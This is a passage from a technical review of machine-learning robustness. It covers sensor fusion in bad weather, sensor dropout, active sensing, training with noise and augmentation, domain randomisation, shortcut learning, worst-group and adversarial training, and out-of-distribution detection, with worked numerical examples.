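Zhao and colleagues tried to make the choice of sensor explicit. Their detector has three branches, one for the cameras, one for the lidar and one for both together. A part of the network called the router chooses a branch for each candidate object, based on the data around the object and an estimate of general conditions such as weather and light. A distant pedestrian who returns few laser points can go to the camera branch while a nearby car in the same scene goes to the branch that uses both sensors.

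During training, the team degraded one sensor at a time and taught the router to choose the other. The extra branches are useful only if the router chooses well between them. On undamaged scenes, the three branches together scored 52.4 without the router and 71.1 with it, compared with 70.7 for an ordinary fused detector.

In fog, the detector scored 69.2 and BEVFusion 54.1. Zhao and colleagues report that the detector beat its best competitor, CMT, by 7.8 points, using a score of 61.4 for CMT. Dong and colleagues give CMT 66.3, which would cut the lead to 2.9 points. BEVFusion with the add-on is even closer to the detector, at 67.9.

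These weather tests use simulated fog and snow. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, used K-Radar, a collection of real drives in which snow, rain or fog sometimes covered the camera's view. They started with two detectors that already combined lidar with radar, L4DR and 3D-LRF, and added a camera with and without a "reliability map", which estimates how far to trust each part of the image. The scores are average precision for detecting cars in a bird's-eye view.

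| Camera's view | L4DR: no camera | Camera | Camera and map | 3D-LRF: no camera | Camera | Camera and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 77.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 | 68.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| Partly covered | 78.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 73.0 | 65.5 | 74.5 |
| Fully covered | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 38.8 | 30.8 | 38.4 |

The camera improved detection when its view was clear and worsened it when snow, rain or fog covered the view. It did more harm when the team trained all of 3D-LRF from scratch with the camera, and the model's score with a covered view fell to 25.4. A completely covered camera provides no useful information, so a detector can do no better than ignore it. With the reliability map, both detectors ignored it almost perfectly.

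The map worked only because the team trained the network to recognise bad pictures. They labelled pictures as clear or fully covered, and trained the network to compare each part of a picture with what the lidar and radar had found in the same place. This is similar to the consistency check, but learned, with the lidar and radar as the reference. When the team left out this training and the network learned the map from detection errors alone, L4DR's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4, below that of a detector with no map. The full method scored 82.0.

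Park and colleagues' map assesses only the camera, so it doesn't protect against a damaged lidar, which did the most harm in Dong and colleagues' tests.

### Missing sensors and weak signals

A sensor network that can tolerate losing some of its sensors may still fail when all of them keep working but noise overwhelms the signal. If eight sensors measure the same thing, each with independent noise of variance 0.08, their average has a variance of 0.01. Losing four sensors raises that variance to 0.02, while adding independent noise of variance 3 to each of the eight raises it to 0.385.

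Kurosawa (2026), in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, tested the difference on 28,462 short recordings from Japanese earthquake sensors, a fibre-optic cable in a borehole in Utah, and a database of machine vibrations. A detector had to determine whether each eight-channel recording contained an event, such as a small earthquake.

Kurosawa trained four networks with sensor dropout, which sets each channel to zero with 20% probability every time the network sees an example. Three were standard designs. The fourth, CEPHALON, was Kurosawa's own and had deliberately redundant parts, including eight parallel "arms" and three output stages. Kurosawa also trained a version of CEPHALON without sensor dropout.

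Each score below is the probability that a detector ranks a random recording containing an event above a random recording without one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −5 decibels, the added noise has about three times the power of the signal.

| Detector | Undamaged | 4 of 8 channels lost | 7 of 8 channels lost | Noise at 0 dB | Noise at −5 dB |
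|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPHALON | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.586 | 0.970 | 0.899 |
| CEPHALON without sensor dropout | 1.000 | 0.741 | 0.543 | 0.808 | 0.603 |
| Convolutional network | 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.744 | about 0.93 | 0.512 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.750 | about 0.82 | 0.502 |
| Small transformer | 0.991 | 0.899 | 0.698 | about 0.89 | 0.698 |

The two convolutional networks handled the loss of half their channels at least as well as CEPHALON, but in heavy noise they did no better than chance. A buyer who tested only for lost channels would have chosen one of them, and scores on undamaged input would not have revealed the problem.

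To find out why CEPHALON tolerated noise, Kurosawa switched off all but one arm and one output stage. The score at −5 decibels fell only from 0.899 to 0.853, whereas training without sensor dropout reduced it to 0.603. Kurosawa concludes that the training matters much more than the extra arms and output stages, and recommends training simple detectors with sensor dropout as an easy way to get much of the robustness needed in the field.

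The results support this advice for lost channels but not for noise, where the convolutional networks failed despite having the same training. CEPHALON's tolerance of noise seems to have required both sensor dropout and some other part of its design. Kurosawa acknowledges such an interaction but did not test which part was responsible.

The noise test may also have been too easy. Kurosawa scaled the added noise to each recording's own power. If that included recordings without an event, louder recordings got louder noise. In the borehole data, events differ from the background mainly by being louder, so CEPHALON could still have used loudness to detect them. This could explain why it scored no worse on the borehole recordings at −10 decibels (0.907) than at −5 (0.893), although the test included only 150 of them. In a real borehole, the background noise is just as loud when there is no event.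 Kurosawa names a test with recorded field noise as the most important next step.

Designers can also allow for sensor failure when deciding where to place sensors. *Robust Optimal Experimental Design Accounting for Sensor Failure* (2026) compares layouts that allow for a failure against layouts that gather the most information when every sensor works. In its example, both methods produced the same layout when each location either had a sensor or didn't. When locations could have fractional weights, the designs differed, and the difference in performance was greater with two failed sensors than with one.

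### Moving the sensor to learn more

Active sensing means choosing the next measurement based on what it is likely to reveal. This can involve moving the sensor, as a driver edges forward to see past a parked van.

Walsh and colleagues used a modified version of StarCraft II to test whether active sensing could help a learning program cope with noise. They had concluded from their expert panel's results that clutter and incomplete information together call for both robustness and learning. The program controlled an aircraft and had to label two ground vehicles as friend or foe. The vehicles drove in fixed, overlapping circles on a map without obstacles. The aircraft's simulated sensor became less accurate with distance, and at 5 pixels or more it was right only 50% of the time. The program's view was 32 pixels square, so the sensor was useful in less than a tenth of that area.

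The experiment combined two programs. One was a learner that improved by trial and error from rewards for correct labels. The other, a sensing adviser, recommended positions for the aircraft. It began with tables, prepared in advance, of how often the sensor mistakes a friend for a foe and the reverse at each distance. At every step, it did the following:

1. It listed the positions to which the aircraft could move.
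2. For each position, it used the error tables to predict which readings the sensor might give, and how likely each was.
3. It calculated how much those readings would reduce its uncertainty on average.
4. It recommended the position with the largest expected reduction.

The learner then decided whether to follow the recommendation or make a different move. After each new reading, the adviser updated its belief about the vehicle.

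The reduction in uncertainty is called information gain, and it can be measured in bits. If p is the probability that a vehicle is a friend, the uncertainty is:

uncertainty = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With no idea either way, p is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Suppose a sensor that is right 90% of the time, for friends and foes alike, now reports "friend". The probability rises to 0.9 and the uncertainty drops to 0.47 bits, so the reading gained 0.53 bits. A report of "foe" would have gained just as much. If the sensor is right only 50% of the time, p stays at 0.5 after any report and the gain is 0. At 70% accuracy it is 0.12 bits. (These figures are arithmetic.)

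When readings are 50% accurate, each carries 0 bits of information and averaging a thousand of them doesn't help, so the aircraft has to move closer.

The main text of the RAND study defines the adviser's reward as the decrease in uncertainty, which is presumably what the program used. An appendix instead gives the reward as the remaining uncertainty, which would favour the least informative position.

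Walsh and colleagues trained the learner under four conditions, with and without sensor noise, and with and without the adviser. The score counts consecutive correct labels, up to 10 for each vehicle, so the maximum is 20. The hours are in-game time.

| | Learner alone | Learner with adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor | Close to 20 after about 50 hours | Close to 20 after about 50 hours |
| Noisy sensor | Still below 10 after 200 hours | Above 10 within 200 hours |

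With a perfect sensor, the learner did not need the adviser and learned to observe both vehicles slightly sooner without its input. With a noisy sensor, the learner never learned to do so on its own. It did learn with the adviser, though more slowly than with a perfect sensor.

The difference is large, but Walsh and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated each condition. Trial-and-error learning can give quite different results from run to run, so a single run of each condition would be weak evidence.

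The experiment also lacks an obvious comparison with a simple rule, such as "fly towards the vehicle you are less sure about". That rule might have done as well as the adviser, because the sensor's accuracy depended only on distance, so the best place to observe a vehicle was close to it. Calculating information gain would matter more where the best position is hard to guess, for example if the sensor worked better from the side than from the front. A real aircraft would also have to weigh information against fuel and danger, as Walsh and colleagues point out, because the best view of an enemy vehicle may be from within its range.

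More importantly, the adviser had tables describing the noise of the same sensor that the simulation used, whereas the learner had to discover the effect of distance. The result therefore shows only that knowledge of a sensor's errors helps a program cope with noise that its designers anticipated. The map also contained no clutter, only the two vehicles.

Suppose dust reduces the sensor's accuracy to 50% at a distance where the table still lists 90%. The adviser would send the aircraft there for an expected 0.53 bits per reading, but the readings would carry no information. It would also treat each random report as 90% accurate. Three random reports agree a quarter of the time, and when they do, the adviser would calculate a 99.9% probability that their label is correct. Operators could detect the drop in accuracy by regularly pointing the sensor at vehicles they can already identify and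 comparing its error rate with the table.

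## Training a model to withstand variation

Better sensors can't remove every disturbance, so developers also train the model to cope with what remains. They can alter the training examples, change the quantity that training minimises, or start from a model already trained on more varied data. Each method assumes something about how conditions will vary, and fails where that assumption is wrong.

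### Adding noise to the training inputs

A simple method is to add fresh random noise to each training input every time the network sees it. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what this does. Take a network with one input x, output y(x) and correct answer t, and add small noise ξ with an average of 0 and a variance of η². The output becomes approximately:

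y(x + ξ) ≈ y(x) + ξ y′(x) + ½ ξ² y″(x)

Here y′ is the slope of the output and y″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Now square the error, y(x + ξ) − t, and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξ average to 0 and ξ² averages to η², which leaves:

average squared error ≈ (y − t)² + η² y′² + η² (y − t) y″

At the best-trained network, y is close to the average of t at each input, so the last term drops out to this order of approximation. Training with noise therefore amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty of η² times the squared slope. This penalises sensitivity, because the slope measures how much the output moves when the input changes slightly. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes that in linear regression the match is exact and the result is ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large weights.

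To see what the penalty does, suppose a machine has two sensors. The first is the bearing sensor described earlier, in good condition (averages of −1 and +1, standard deviation 1). The second is faint but precise. It averages −0.1 and +0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A linear rule fitted to clean readings gives the second sensor 40 times the weight of the first. A rule fitted after adding noise of variance 0.25 to both readings gives it only half the weight of the first. (These figures are arithmetic.)

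| Rule fitted to | Error on clean readings | Error on noisy readings |
|---|---|---|
| Clean readings | 1.3% | 40.2% |
| Noisy readings | 14.7% | 18.0% |

The second rule makes little use of the faint signal and is no better than the first at extracting it from the noise. This is sensible in a noisy factory, but it discards useful information when the factory is quiet.

Bishop's result assumes noise that is small, averages zero and is uncorrelated between inputs. A sensor with a constant offset of 1 breaks the second condition, and fog, which changes neighbouring pixels together, breaks the third. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992) point out in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* that training with noise also takes longer, because the network must see each example many more times for the noise to average out.

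### Augmentation

Data augmentation exposes a model to a wider range of changes during training. Developers add blurred, cropped or recoloured copies of the training pictures and keep the original labels. The method assumes that the label is still right after the change. This is true for a mirrored picture of a cat, but mirroring a "turn left" sign turns it into a "turn right" sign, so the original label is wrong.

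Training on the exact disturbance that will occur can work very well. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six distortions that are rare even among pictures from the web. Mosaic, for example, rebuilds a photograph from small pictures of similar colours, and Stickers covers parts of it with patches of other images. The team tested how well a large model trained on web pictures could choose among 16 kinds of object, then trained it further on about 336,000 distorted photographs.

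| | Undistorted | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 99.8% | 45.2% | 51.2% | 24.6% |
| After | 99.2% | 80.6% | 93.6% | 67.4% |

Training on distorted pictures quadrupled the error rate on undistorted ones, from 0.2% to 0.8%. Li and colleagues ran this experiment to find out whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to recognise the object. They don't recommend it as a route to robustness, because the model probably learned features peculiar to these distortions. Yeo (2023), in *Making Computer Vision Models Robust and Adaptive*, notes that training-time methods in general try to anticipate how the data will shift, so predictions may be unreliable under shifts that training did not account for.

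Developers can also train a model to repair damage to its internal representation of a picture. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports gains from this under noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions on all 11 benchmarks tested. On one set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.4% under severe noise and from 61.9% to 63.5% on clean pictures, so making a model more robust doesn't always reduce its accuracy on clean pictures.

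### Varying the simulator

Robots often learn in simulation, where a fall breaks nothing. The danger is that a robot learns to walk on the simulator's floor and no other. Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings throughout training. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the objective:

choose θ to maximise the average of J(θ, ξ), with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

Here θ stands for the parameters of the robot's control program, ξ for settings such as friction and camera position, and J for the expected reward under those settings. The developers choose p(ξ), the range of settings and how often each occurs. The method can help if the real robot's settings fall within or near that range, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that the method gives no guarantee outside the range.

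Training on too wide a range of variation can also make a model perform worse. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three ranges for a walking robot. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with a narrow range, 0.20 with a medium one and 0.27 with a wide one. A robot that has to stay upright on both ice and rubber learns cautious movements and uses them on ordinary floors too.

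The factors worth varying depend on the task. For robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found the largest gains from varying camera position and table height, and the best results from varying all five factors at once. For a self-balancing bicycle, *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports no clear benefit from varying how strongly the motors respond.

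*SPiDR* (2025) constructs a case in which a trained robot breaks a safety limit even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. With invented figures for illustration, the limit might be a 1% chance of collision, with every simulator estimating the chance for a fast route at 0.97 to 0.99% when the real chance is 1.01%. The robot takes the fast route because that route is within the limit in every simulator. A safety margin would prevent this, but averaging over more simulators that all err in the same direction would not.

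Theory also supports choosing the range carefully. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) describes a known upper limit on the loss in moving from simulation to reality. The limit grows with N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, so going from 10 to 20 candidates raises it about tenfold. Using recordings from the real robot to choose the settings avoids spreading the training over implausible ones.

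The same idea applies to chatbots that operate other software. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) trains them on examples with misspelt text, temporary faults in the services they call, and clutter in the form of irrelevant tools.

### Shortcuts

A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a cue that goes with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. To study this, researchers built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so the background alone gives the right label for most pictures. In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022), a model with ordinary training correctly labelled only 60% of the minority pictures, those of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

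Yeo gives two causes. Training collections are biased, for instance because photographers tend to photograph objects in similar ways. Networks also tend to use simple cues, such as background or texture, where these predict the answer. Blurring the training pictures doesn't prevent this, because a network can still use a blurred lake to predict a duck.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, tested whether augmentation is enough for robots. They studied models that turn a camera picture and a written instruction into movements. Their method, DILL, works in two stages:

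1. The team alters short videos of robot tasks by changing the viewpoint, background, camera or picture quality. One network learns to give the same embedding to two altered versions of the same video. A second learns to recognise the alteration, and a penalty keeps the two kinds of information apart.
2. The robot's model learns to predict, from the current picture and the instruction, the first network's embedding of what will happen next. It chooses its movements using this prediction and a description of the present scene from which training has tried to remove the effects of viewpoint and picture quality.

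In the first test, the simulated robot learned one group of tasks only from camera positions on the left and another only from the right. The team then swapped the positions. A model with ordinary training never completed the instructed task. Its shortcut score, which measures how often a robot does the task previously paired with the camera position, was 0.73. A version that had the augmented data but predicted ordinary video features also never succeeded, and its shortcut score was 0.65. DILL succeeded 58% of the time, with a shortcut score of 0.05.

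The second test disturbed the camera image in four ways. The control had the same basic design and augmented data as DILL but learned only to copy the demonstrated movements. OpenVLA-OFT is an existing model. The figures are success rates.

| Model | Undisturbed | Camera moved | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DILL | 81.6% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 68.7% | 69.1% |
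| Control | 82.0% | 39.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 6.3% | 38.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3% | 10.4% | 76.8% | 93.6% | 49.9% | 57.7% |

The control shows that augmented data alone don't explain DILL's results. What the model had to learn from the data mattered at least as much, especially under noise.

These disturbances were not entirely unforeseen, because DILL's first stage had included changes of viewpoint and picture quality. A test on a real robot is more informative because it used shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter that had not been among the training alterations. DILL succeeded 82.0% of the time, compared with 64.0% for a model without its extra training.

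A buyer might still prefer OpenVLA-OFT, which is 13.7 points better in undisturbed conditions and 11.4 points worse on average in disturbed ones. From these figures, we can calculate that DILL completes more tasks only if disturbances, in the same mix, affect more than about 55% of the work. In a workshop with a fixed camera and changing light, OpenVLA-OFT is better throughout. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, which arises because a background can mislead a model in one setting and help it in another.

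### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which tolerates a bad result for a small group. If the training data fall into groups with shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and Lᵢ(θ) is the average loss in group i for a model with parameters θ, the two objectives are:

average loss: choose θ to minimise p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + …

worst-group loss: choose θ to minimise the largest of L₁(θ), L₂(θ), …

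Suppose 95% of the pictures show birds on their usual background and 5% don't. A developer has to choose between two models, using error rates as the loss.

| Model | Error in the 95% group | Error in the 5% group | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9% | 40% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.25% | 10% |

A has the lower average error, but B has the lower error on the worst group. If the small group grows from 5% to more than 9.1% of cases, B also has the lower average error. An unpredictable mix of cases is therefore a reason to choose B, as it was for keeping the bearing threshold at 0.

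The usual method of worst-group training keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. This failed at first in large neural networks. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) explains that such a network can fit every training example perfectly and make errors only on new ones. The training loss is then close to zero in all groups, so no group stands out as needing more weight. Stopping the training early, or penalising large parameters more than usual, fixed much of this problem and raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks. In the 2022 Waterbirds comparison, worst-group training raised accuracy on the minority from 60% to 83%.

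The method needs a group label for every training and validation example, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that these labels are often missing. Nobody can label the background until someone suspects that it misleads the model. According to *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026), the size of the smallest group also limits the guarantees. With 50 pictures in a group and a true error of 10%, the measured error will typically be off by about 4 percentage points.

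Noise in one group can also stop the worst-group objective from rewarding improvements in others. If one group consists of readings from the noisy bearing sensor described earlier, no rule can get its error below 30.9%, so reducing another group's error below 30.9% doesn't improve the objective. Comparing each group's error with the lowest achievable for that group avoids this, but developers rarely know that minimum.

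### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs they have altered slightly in the direction that most harms its answer, to help it resist attackers. Earlier research had found that this can make the model rely more on misleading cues such as backgrounds. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) works out when this happens, using a model of the data with two features, a reliable one that always matches the label and a misleading one that usually does.

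The result depends on which feature separates the classes more clearly. Suppose the reliable feature averages −2 and +2 in the two classes and the misleading one −1 and +1. An attack that can move each feature by up to 0.5 shrinks these averages to 1.5 and 0.5. The reliable feature was twice as strong as the misleading one and is now three times as strong, so a model trained on the attacked data will tend to rely on it more. If the misleading feature starts out stronger, the same attack increases its advantage instead. (This simplified example is arithmetic.)

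Wang and colleagues found that attacks of this kind could also reduce reliance on the misleading feature when it was only moderately correlated with the label. Attacks that limit the total change, rather than the change to each feature, gave no consistent benefit. These results come from theory and synthetic data with linear classifiers. It is hard to measure how clearly a background or a bird's shape separates the classes in real pictures, so developers can't yet use the results to decide whether adversarial training will help.

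### Robustness that fades during training

Some robustness may appear without any special training method and then disappear. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, compared how networks represent clean and corrupted versions of the same picture at different points in training. In the first layers, which handle edges and textures, the two representations were most alike early on and became less similar as training continued.

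The team tried two remedies. One freezes the first layers early in training while the later layers continue to learn. The other resets the first layers to an earlier state and then lets them change only slowly. On ImageNet-C, the set of corrupted photographs described earlier, accuracy rose from 39.2% to 42.5% with freezing and to 43.1% with resetting.

It is less certain that the first layers learn something robust and then lose it. Yang and colleagues froze these layers at various points between the start of training and the 40th pass through the data, and found that freezing them later made the model slightly less robust. If layers frozen before they have learned anything do as well as any others, part of the benefit must come from preventing them from adapting closely to clean pictures.

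The remedies also show when a gain on one corruption lowers accuracy elsewhere. Yang and colleagues combined them with AugMix, which blends several altered versions of each picture, and AutoAugment, which uses alterations found by an automated search. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

| Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | ImageNet-C error | Error on a second set of corruptions |
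|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 76.1% | 71.7 | 74.0 |
| AugMix, layers frozen | 76.2% | 70.8 | 73.6 |
| AugMix, layers reset | 74.1% | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| AutoAugment | 76.4% | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| AutoAugment, layers frozen | 74.3% | 70.6 | 78.6 |
| AutoAugment, layers reset | 74.3% | 69.7 | 76.6 |

Freezing with AugMix improved all three measures slightly. Resetting with AugMix improved results on ImageNet-C much more, but it scored 2 points lower on clean pictures and did worse on the second set. A team that tested only on ImageNet-C would have chosen resetting and missed both declines.

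The gains were even smaller on photographs taken in real fog, rain or snow, or at night. For two networks that label each part of a street scene, the method added 3.7 and 3.1 points on artificially corrupted pictures, but only 0.1 and 0.7 on these photographs. Yang and colleagues describe their method as a way to handle low-level corruptions, not every kind of shift.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

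Most developers now take a model already trained on a very large collection of data, a stage called pretraining, and fine-tune it on a smaller set for their own task. Pretraining widens the training distribution, so fewer conditions are new to the model. It also makes robustness harder to measure, as the dispute over CLIP showed, because the training data may already include the test conditions. Li and colleagues found the same problem with ImageNet-C, because LAION, a large web collection, already contains pictures that resemble its corruptions. The model that scored 99.8% on undistorted photographs and 24.6% with stickers had been pretrained on such a collection.

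Fine-tuning can undo some of the robustness gained from broad training data. Fine-tuning data usually come from a few places, and the loss doesn't reward the model for keeping abilities that those data don't test. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of 84 CLIP models by Tu and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning can weaken a helpful reliance on shape. One remedy is to train on the broad data and the new data together. *Physical AI* describes a robot-pushing experiment in which training on simulated and real data together worked better than pretraining in simulation and then fine-tuning on real data. Fine-tuning on the real data after the joint training did not consistently help.

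### Whether scale solves the problem

Developers could skip most of these methods if larger models trained on more data became robust by themselves. The best evidence that this happens comes from Li and colleagues, who compared 58 vision models with 19 people on the six new distortions. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of them, whereas a few years earlier people had been far ahead. People still did better than every model on the strongest version of one distortion, in which bent vertical lines replace the picture. The models also made different mistakes from people, so a person checking their work may not expect them.

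This comparison doesn't separate a model's size from the amount and variety of its data. Tests that vary only the size are much less favourable to larger models. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that larger versions of standard classifiers did no better on Waterbirds or on tumour images from a new hospital. On satellite pictures, only the first increase in size helped. A larger network trained on the same pictures can use the same shortcut, because a water background still predicts a waterbird in those pictures.

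Vision-language models show a similar pattern. Saxena and colleagues, as reported earlier, found no reliable advantage for larger models. *BRUCE* (2026), which tests models on corrupted scientific images, puts a model with 8 billion parameters in the same top group as one with 72 billion. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), laying text over the picture changed 25.4% of the answers of the smallest Qwen3-VL model (2 billion parameters) and between 38.5% and 48.8% of the answers of the three larger ones.

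That last result makes larger models look worse than they are. The smallest model was right only 35.9% of the time on undisturbed pictures, and a model that often picks the same option whatever the picture shows will seldom change its answer. Larger models were generally more accurate, so a user may well get more correct answers from them even if they are less stable.

These tests cover open models of moderate size and older commercial ones, so they don't settle how the largest systems of late 2026 would do, but they count against the claim that size is enough. More data can help where it breaks the link between a cue and a label. For example, pictures of ducks on lawns can make a model rely less on water to recognize ducks, while more pictures of ducks on lakes would only strengthen that reliance.

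## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and failing safely

Training covers only the variation that developers thought to include, so a robust system also has to detect unfamiliar inputs and respond to them safely. Detecting them is harder for learned systems than for ordinary programs. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, points out that conventional software often crashes or displays an error when it fails, whereas learned systems often fail silently. For example, an image classifier that receives a picture unlike anything in its training still outputs an ordinary-looking label.

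### Four ways to notice an unfamiliar input

The simplest signal is the model's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of a class = e^(score of that class) / (sum of e^(score) over all classes)

Suppose an animal classifier gives a picture scores of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse. The probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Scores of 1, −2 and −3 give exactly the same probabilities, because only the differences between the scores matter. A washing machine might match all three classes badly and still come out as a cat with 93.6% confidence. (The figures in this subsection are arithmetic.)

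A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Developers can improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number before applying the formula. Dividing by 2 lowers the cat's probability from 93.6% to 73.6%. Developers choose the number that best fits a set of labelled cases, so the correction is reliable only for cases like those. For the bearing sensor described earlier, a reading of 1 means an 88% chance that the bearing is worn. If the sensor slips and every reading is 1 too high, a reading of 1 means only a 50% chance, but the model still outputs 88%.

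Another signal is how far an input's embedding lies from those of the training examples. One common method measures the distance to, say, the tenth-nearest training example and raises an alarm if it exceeds a set limit. This catches the washing machine if its embedding is unlike any animal's. But the embedding may resemble an animal's, because training on cats, dogs and horses rewards a network only for representing features that tell those animals apart. The method can also raise needless alarms, for instance about a foggy picture of a cat that the model would have classified correctly.

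Developers can also train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, using different random starting points or samples of data. Inputs on which the models disagree may be unfamiliar, because flexible networks can differ widely where no training data constrain them. However, models trained on similar data can learn the same shortcut, such as labelling any animal on water as a duck, and so agree on a wrong answer.

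Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, which contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, developers could do the following:

1. Set aside 99 labelled cases that the model did not train on.
2. For each case, calculate how badly the correct label fits, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
3. Sort these 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
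4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the limit.

This works if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally probable. The score of the new case's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This chance doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but a poor model produces larger sets.

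Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. When the bearing sensor is in good condition and the set of labelled cases is very large, the method outputs both labels for readings between −0.28 and 0.28 and one label for all others. The output includes the correct label 90% of the time. If the sensor slips by 1, that rate drops to 80% overall and 61% for healthy bearings. With the noisy sensor, it drops to 74%. Even without a shift, 90% is an average, and the rate can be much lower in rare conditions.

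The next table compares the four signals on two faults. A short circuit produces a reading of 8, far above anything in the training data, and a slipped sensor produces a reading of 1.

| Signal | Reading of 8 (short circuit) | Reading of 1 (sensor slipped by 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the bearing is worn | Over 99.99% | 88% |
| Distance from the nearest class average | 7 standard deviations | 0 |
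| Ensemble of five rules, with thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2 | All give "worn" | All give "worn" |
| Conformal set | "Worn" only | "Worn" only |

Only distance detects the short circuit. The rule's confidence is highest for that reading, because it keeps rising as readings move away from the threshold. None of the signals detects the slip, because a reading of 1 is ordinary. To detect it, engineers would have to compare the sensor with another one or track its readings over time.

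### How well detectors do on benchmarks

Out-of-distribution detection means flagging inputs that differ from those on which the model trained. Researchers usually report two scores, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the measure used earlier for the earthquake detectors, is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines FPR95 as the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. If unfamiliar inputs count as the positives, this is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Some researchers count familiar inputs as the positives instead, which makes FPR95 the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

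*AOE* (2026) reports results for plain softmax confidence on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark, using two classifiers. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and the other on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

| Classifier | Unfamiliar pictures | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar to the training pictures | 88.0% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Very different | 90.7% | 31.7% |
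| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 80.3% | 54.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Very different | 77.8% | 58.7% |

The CIFAR-100 classifier was slightly worse at flagging very different pictures than similar ones, so a picture that looks strange to a person may not lower a model's confidence. This classifier also correctly classified only 77.3% of familiar pictures, compared with 95.1% for the other classifier. It was probably unsure about many familiar pictures, which would make low confidence a weaker sign that a picture is unfamiliar.

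Newer detectors do better on average, but their performance varies greatly with the type of unfamiliar picture. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) estimates how much an input would have to change before the classifier gave a different answer. With a classifier of 200 kinds of object, its AUROC was 99.6% on one collection of unfamiliar pictures, 96.3% on another, 93.7% on textures and 80.6% on SSB-hard, whose classes resemble the training classes. The average AUROC was 92.6%, with an FPR95 of 33.6%.

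The differences between the leading methods are much smaller than that. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) claims the best overall result on a benchmark with 1,000 classes, leading the next method by 0.88 points in AUROC and 2.59 in FPR95. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) acknowledges that its method isn't the best on every dataset and finds that several older methods are strongly biased towards particular datasets. A hospital that expects scans from a new machine should therefore test detectors on scans from other machines, and give little weight to a one-point lead in a general ranking.

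### Why no detector can catch everything

Developers can show a detector plenty of familiar inputs but not the unfamiliar ones that nobody has thought of. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove that in several settings no method can be relied on to come close to the best available rule for every kind of unfamiliar input, however many familiar examples it gets.

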